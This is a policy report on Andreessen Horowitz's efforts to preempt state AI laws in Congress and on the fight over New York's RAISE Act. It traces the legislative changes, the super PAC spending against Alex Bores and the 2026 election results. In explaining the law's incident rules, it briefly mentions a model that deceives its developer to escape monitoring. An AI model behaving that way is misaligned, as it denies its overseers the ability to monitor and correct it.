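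It also matters whether Congress would have used the time to legislate. Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 1047, noted that companies had called for a national law when California passed its privacy law in 2018, and that six years later Congress still had not passed one.

### The defense bill and the executive order

Republican leaders tried again in November 2025 through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill that Congress treats as essential. According to StateScoop, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said they were circulating language to revive the ban. MacKenzie's *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA*, an account from an opposing group, reports that neither chamber's version of the bill had included preemption and that the leaders did not publish their text.

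Sacks led the push, but members of the defense committees resisted. By early December Scalise conceded that the bill "wasn't the best place" for the measure. Insurance Journal's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) lists a16z, Meta, OpenAI and Google among the losers. All four had argued for a federal standard that would preempt state laws. Some proposals contained a narrow set of federal standards, but Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025) describes the one that failed as overriding most state AI laws without adding a federal framework.

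Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* attributes both defeats to the lack of a meaningful federal standard. McCune seems to have drawn a similar lesson. He said in April 2026 that the White House and a16z had moved to comprehensive proposals, including the firm's December roadmap, because of the earlier attempts. But the roadmap's additions were mostly about children, fraud and government capacity, while many of the moratorium's critics wanted rules for developers.

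With Congress unwilling to preempt state AI laws, Trump promised on social media to issue a "ONE RULE" executive order, complaining that companies could not be expected to seek 50 approvals. California's SB 53, the main frontier law then on the books, requires no such approval. According to StateScoop, a draft of the order had proposed a litigation task force to challenge state AI laws and limits on funding for states that enforce them. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) reported that Trump signed the order on December 11, 2025. The signed order established the task force.

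An executive order cannot override a state law by itself. The government has to persuade a court that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal statute. But litigation can pressure a state before any court rules. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) reports that Colorado's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement on the day the Justice Department joined xAI's case against the state.

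The Revolving Door Project, citing Bloomberg, says that a16z helped shape the order. The claim is plausible because White House officials often consult McCune, but it is secondhand and leaves unclear which parts the firm influenced. McCune publicly gave the president and his advisers "a lot of credit" for their work on AI policy. One of those he named was Sriram Krishnan, a former colleague at the firm.

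### The White House framework

The order also called for recommendations to Congress, which the White House published in March 2026. McCune summed up their themes as children, communities, copyright and censorship, though they also covered fraud and worker retraining. The recommendations asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and to set a "minimally burdensome national standard", while leaving states their traditional police powers and control over zoning.

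Perault welcomed the framework because its preemption section dealt more with development than with harmful use, and because it contained few new duties for developers. It came closer to the roadmap than any previous federal proposal. It would have protected more state laws than the moratorium and imposed about as few requirements on companies that build models.

The phrase "undue burdens" is vague, however. A state could argue that an annual audit is a reasonable burden, and a16z would surely disagree. Unless Congress defined the term, courts would have to decide law by law which burdens are undue, much as they do under the Commerce Clause.

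McCune said Democrats found the framework too thin. Since the firm would not accept the safety duties Democrats wanted, he and Perault looked for other things to offer them. Perault suggested more resources for civil rights enforcement. McCune proposed writing the Center for AI Standards and Innovation into law and adding a strong version of the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), a bipartisan bill that predates the current debate about AI. He had reservations about KOSA and accused some lawmakers of using children's bills as a "shell" for bans on AI. He said he would not be surprised if Congress acted by the end of the year, or if it took another two years.

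### The June 2026 proposals

On June 4, 2026, Obernolte returned to the problem of preempting state laws without a federal standard to replace them. He and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the draft Great American AI Act. It would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", as Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports. Large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks. They would also face audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

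The draft's preemption clause adopts the line between development and use that a16z had been advocating since February 2025, but only for three years. Its federal rules differ sharply from the roadmap. The federal audit requirement would be heavier than that of the strictest state law, in Illinois, which requires one audit a year. Bullock had argued that Congress should preempt only as much as it regulates, and the draft comes much closer to that principle than the moratorium did.

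The firm opposes such duties, even if they fall mainly on large developers. It probably wants to keep the preemption clause and drop most of what Trahan got in return.

The draft also faced opposition from House Democrats, who rejected it within hours, and from labor unions and consumer advocates. One safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

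Blackburn was meanwhile negotiating a different deal with the White House. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on June 8 that she wanted to combine preemption with the Senate version of KOSA, age verification requirements, and the NO FAKES Act, which targets deepfakes. She had helped defeat the moratorium a year earlier and was now offering to override state laws in exchange for federal protections in the areas she had tried to exempt.

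This was an easier trade for a16z. McCune had himself suggested adding KOSA, and the roadmap already accepted parental consent for young children. Apart from age verification, which could be costly for startups, the package concerned how people use AI and what children see online. As reported, it did not include audits or safety frameworks for frontier developers.

*AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* (2026), a news item that Senator Elizabeth Warren's office posted on June 3, said the industry was lobbying harder as the chances of passing a bill that year shrank.

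### Congress after the November 2026 elections

Neither proposal became law before the elections. In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus in Congress and a president still opposed to regulation. In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) saw more willingness to regulate AI development but expected slow progress. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing before the elections was a weak one on electricity costs.

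Cantwell had proposed her own framework for frontier AI by October. Londono (2026) argued in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, that any such law would be worthwhile only if it preempted state laws.

This year's defense bill gives supporters of preemption one more chance before the new Congress meets. Cooper and Burke (2026) note in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version by mid-October. No prominent reports of an attempt to add preemption had appeared by early December, but this is weak reassurance for opponents because last year's attempt began after both chambers had written their bills.

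Smith (2026) reports in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that Democrats will hold both chambers from January 2027, and suggests that this could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws. Democratic leaders will decide which bills reach a vote, and many of their members want duties for developers that a16z opposes. They will still need Republican votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, and Trump could veto what they pass. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) hopes the threat of a veto will push Democrats toward lighter rules.

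A compromise would probably have to resemble the Obernolte–Trahan draft more than the roadmap, with real federal duties in exchange for limited preemption. Outside groups will resist even that compromise. EPIC has fought every federal move toward preemption since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

If the two sides cannot agree, Trump's veto can still protect a16z from a demanding federal law, but it cannot block the state laws the firm went to Congress to stop.

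## New York's RAISE Act and the money spent against it

While Congress debated whether to override state AI laws, groups backed by a16z and its founders were fighting one in New York, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The state legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, but only after its sponsors agreed to rewrite it. The rewritten law takes effect on January 1, 2027. By the time Hochul signed it, one of the sponsors, Assembly Member Alex Bores, was running for Congress, and a super PAC network that a16z's founders helped fund was running ads against him.

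### How the law differs from the bill

New York's governor can sign a bill on condition that legislators amend it later. The table compares the bill legislators first passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), with its replacement, the Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

| | Bill passed in June 2025 | Law from January 1, 2027 |
|---|---|---|
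| Models covered | Over 10^26 training operations and $100 million in computing costs, or distilled from such a model for over $5 million | Over 10^26 training operations, at any cost |
| Developers with the main duties | Over $100 million spent on training covered models | Over $500 million in revenue the previous year |
| Release of dangerous models | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban |
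| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including some events that only raise the risk of harm | Within 72 hours, in most cases only after harm; 24 hours if there is imminent danger |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Because of the revenue threshold, well-funded companies that sell little are exempt from the main duties, however powerful their models are. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, a startup thought to be training large models without revenue. But the law is broader than the bill in that it has no cost test for models. As computing gets cheaper, more companies will pass 10^26 operations for less than $100 million. They will have to publish basic facts about each new model and report critical incidents, although the attorney general can fine only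 large developers for failing to.

The law requires large developers to comply with their own published safety frameworks. A company that promised not to release models above a certain level of risk could therefore be fined for releasing one. But the company writes its own promise and can later weaken that promise if it publishes a justification within 30 days. The earlier bill would have let the attorney general ask a court to block a dangerous release even if the developer's own protocol allowed it.

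The law kept the bill's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents but changed the definition of an incident. Under the bill, a developer would have had to report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) if the theft clearly raised the risk of critical harm. The law generally requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury. It requires a report before harm occurs only if a model, outside a test, deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Apart from that exception, San Francisco Public Press is right to describe the new definition as applying only after harm has occurred.

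Some of the changes made the law stricter. It covers risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, while the bill set the number at 100. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They must register with a new state office and help fund it. Those that are privately held must name any owner of 5% or more, which could include venture capital firms. The office may add reporting requirements by regulation.

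### The objections and the sponsors' replies

In mid-2025, Perault discussed the bill on a16z's behalf in *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast whose network the firm had recently acquired. He doubted that a threshold based on training costs would spare startups, because a technical colleague had told him that "every model costs $100 million to build". He also thought the state could add up the costs of smaller models, so that a startup building many $25 million models would eventually count as a large developer.

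These claims conflict, since no startup can build $25 million models if every model costs $100 million. The bill as passed also contradicts most of the second claim, though Perault may have been describing an earlier draft. It counted only spending on frontier models, which it defined as models that cost more than $100 million each or were distilled from such a model for more than $5 million. A startup that trained 20 models from scratch at $25 million each would have spent $500 million and still been exempt. If it had distilled five models from a frontier model at $25 million each, it would have spent $125 million and been covered.

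Perault preferred a revenue threshold, because a company with enough revenue can afford to comply. He also repeated the firm's complaint that safety protocols prevent little harm. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, agreed that such protocols offer weak protection but thought they would at least keep the public from "flying blind". He added that punishing harm afterwards is of little use if the harm is as large as a pandemic.

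Perault answered that society had not responded to COVID by making dangerous virus research illegal, presumably because the research is also valuable. The comparison does not fit the bill well, because the bill would have let a company build and study a dangerous model but not release it. Its safety duties applied before a developer deployed a model, and its definition of "deploy" excluded training and evaluation. Perault's point about protocols applies better to the final law, which lacks the release ban.

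The American Innovators Network, the a16z-backed coalition that had lobbied for the moratorium, sent legislators a memo against the RAISE Act and two other AI bills. According to Route Fifty's *‘Little tech’ lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills*, the network argued that the bills would restrict open-source development and strengthen the largest technology companies. It also warned that students might face rules meant for companies like OpenAI. The RAISE Act exempted academic research at universities and applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million, so it was very unlikely to affect students in this way, and the warning may have been about the other two bills.

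State Senator Andrew Gounardes, the bill's other sponsor, replied that its opponents would not drive their own children at 150 miles an hour without a seatbelt or an airbag. Bores first responded by criticizing one of a16z's hires, which did not address the memo. He later told Transformer that AI companies had made safety commitments to the White House in 2023 but then released models without public safety documents, so the law had to set a minimum that competition could not erode. He also said he had sent early drafts to the leading AI companies, and he complained, without naming a16z, that venture capital groups in California had declined to propose specific edits.

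### Whether the firm got the bill rewritten

The American Innovators Network signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 in 2025, according to state disclosures reviewed by Transformer. One contract covered "grassroots mobilization" through petitions, social media and community outreach. The network also spent more than $100,000 on digital ads against the RAISE Act and other New York bills. Nearly $60,000 of that went to Google ads about the RAISE Act, and those ads appeared more than 6 million times. These figures don't show how much a16z contributed.

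Lapowsky's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* reports that in December 2025 Hochul proposed replacing the whole bill with text copied almost word for word from SB 53, which California had adopted that September. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that the sponsors then won back the 72-hour deadline and more detailed safety plans. They failed to restore the release ban or the threshold based on computing costs.

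Andreessen Horowitz and its allies probably added to the pressure on Hochul. Gounardes told San Francisco Public Press that he "felt a lot of pressure from the VC community" during the negotiations, and named the firm. The super PAC network released its first ad against Bores the same week as Hochul's rewrite, more than six months before his primary. One person who had seen the rewrite told Lapowsky their "gut reaction" was that the super PAC had scared the governor. Hochul's spokesperson said that campaign donations don't affect her decisions.

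Many others wanted changes too. The trade groups NetChoice and Chamber of Progress asked for a veto. Tech:NYC, which represents the city's technology companies, wanted the bill to look more like California's law. After the signing, it welcomed the result as a step toward "reducing patchwork policy" (Tech:NYC, 2025). David Dayen reports in The American Prospect that Tech:NYC and Ron Conway, an investor who backs the super PAC, had each recently held fundraisers for Hochul. Bores had also co-hosted a fundraiser for her, which raised nearly $250,000. Hochul objected in her approval message that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*).

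Of the changes, the revenue threshold most resembles a request from a16z, since Perault had argued for one months earlier. But California's SB 53 already had the same threshold, and Hochul copied much else from that law, including safety frameworks and incident reports that the firm opposes. She might well have proposed the California text even if a16z had not been involved, because it was a compromise that another large Democratic state had already adopted and the biggest developers were already subject to it.

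In May 2026, Gounardes introduced another bill, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which would go further than the original by requiring large developers to hire an outside verifier every year to check whether they follow their own frameworks.

### Who paid for Leading the Future

Leading the Future, the super PAC network that attacked Bores, has one affiliate for Democrats, Think Big, and one for Republicans, American Mission. Fortune described Andreessen Horowitz as a backer when the network launched in August 2025, and many later reports did the same.

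Reports based on the campaign finance filings mostly name the founders as the donors. According to the news outlet NOTUS, the January 2026 filing shows that Andreessen and Horowitz each "personally" gave $12.5 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife also gave $12.5 million each. The super PAC raised another $25 million in the first quarter of 2026. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) attributes that money to a16z and the two founders together, but Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026) names only the founders. Bloomberg's account fits better with the later reported total of $25 million from each man, because each had to give another $12.5 million to reach that total, which would account for all the money raised that quarter.

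The firm has made political donations in its own name before, giving $44 million as AH Capital Management to Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC, in the 2024 elections (Fortune, 2024). The founders' gifts to Leading the Future are therefore good evidence of what they want, and their views surely matter at a16z, but the gifts are not payments by the firm.

Leading the Future said in April 2026 that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, but the super PAC itself had reported receiving only about $75 million since its launch. The rest may have been pledges or money for the network's advocacy group, Build American AI. Pledges are not always paid, and *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that Brockman told OpenAI's staff he had no plans to give a second $25 million. Adding the affiliates' receipts to the main super PAC's would count some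 money twice, because much of the affiliates' money comes from the main super PAC. *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (Axios, 2026) reports that the main super PAC transferred $10 million to each affiliate in the second quarter alone.

### The campaign against Bores

Leading the Future wants a single national AI law that overrides state laws, and its leaders called the RAISE Act an example of the patchwork they oppose. Bores was running in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District, in Manhattan. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, while Public First, a rival network that favors stronger safeguards, spent about $15 million for him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts their combined spending on Bores lower, at $21.3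 million, which was over 40% of what the two networks spent on all primaries.

Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit associated with Public First, according to Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*. Sledge reports that the company stipulated that its money not go to elections. Even with that restriction, a large gift to the nonprofit could free other donors' money for campaigns. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million himself.

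Bores lost in June 2026, finishing second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. The result is hard to credit to Leading the Future's money, because the network backing Bores spent nearly twice as much. His defeat kept a prominent opponent of Leading the Future out of Congress, but it may not have added a vote for preemption. The spending may still have frightened other legislators. Sledge describes Fairshake's strategy, which the AI groups copied, as building a huge fund, using it to punish candidates who opposed the regulations its backers preferred, and giving money to allies in both parties. Bores said the spending had drawn attention to AI as an issue, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

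### The November results

Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. The Republicans it backed in three competitive races all lost: Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate race, Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina. Gage concludes that the network lost every competitive race it entered. But she lists Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat who won with its support, separately from its wins in safe seats, so the record depends on which races count as competitive.

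The network described its work as a "multi-cycle effort" and said that "2028 will show who actually cares". It has more than $20 million left, so it can afford to continue. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October, before the election, that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

A super PAC can also report a high success rate by supporting candidates who were going to win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

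Estimates of total AI spending differ. White's tracker counts $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, while Transformer's counts $72.3 million, of which $27.9 million came from groups that favor lighter regulation and $44.4 million from groups that favor stricter rules. Much of the gap could come from how each tracker decides which groups are AI groups. Transformer's total includes two groups that campaign against the industry's influence and are funded partly by unions or Democratic donors. Timing may also matter, because Gage took Transformer's figures on November 6, before the groups' post-election reports were due. Both trackers count expenditures, so their totals are much smaller than the sums donors gave. Figures for a single race can differ too. Press reports put Leading the Future's spending for Graham at $4.8 million, but Gage found $3.2 million in the federal records that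 Transformer's tracker uses.

The Democrats' gain of more than 40 House seats makes it even harder to estimate what the money achieved. All three of Leading the Future's losing candidates in competitive races were Republicans, and they might have lost by as much or more without its help. The Democrats Public First backed also won and most of its Republicans lost, although it supported both for the same reasons. Gage warns of the same problem in judging two groups that opposed candidates friendly to the AI industry. All 11 of their targets lost, but most were Republicans.

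A fair test would compare similar candidates in similar districts, some with AI money and some without. Three competitive losses are too few for that, and the network chose which races to enter. In South Carolina, data centers also gave voters a reason to vote against Graham that was unrelated to super PACs. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline", and on election day voters elsewhere rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.
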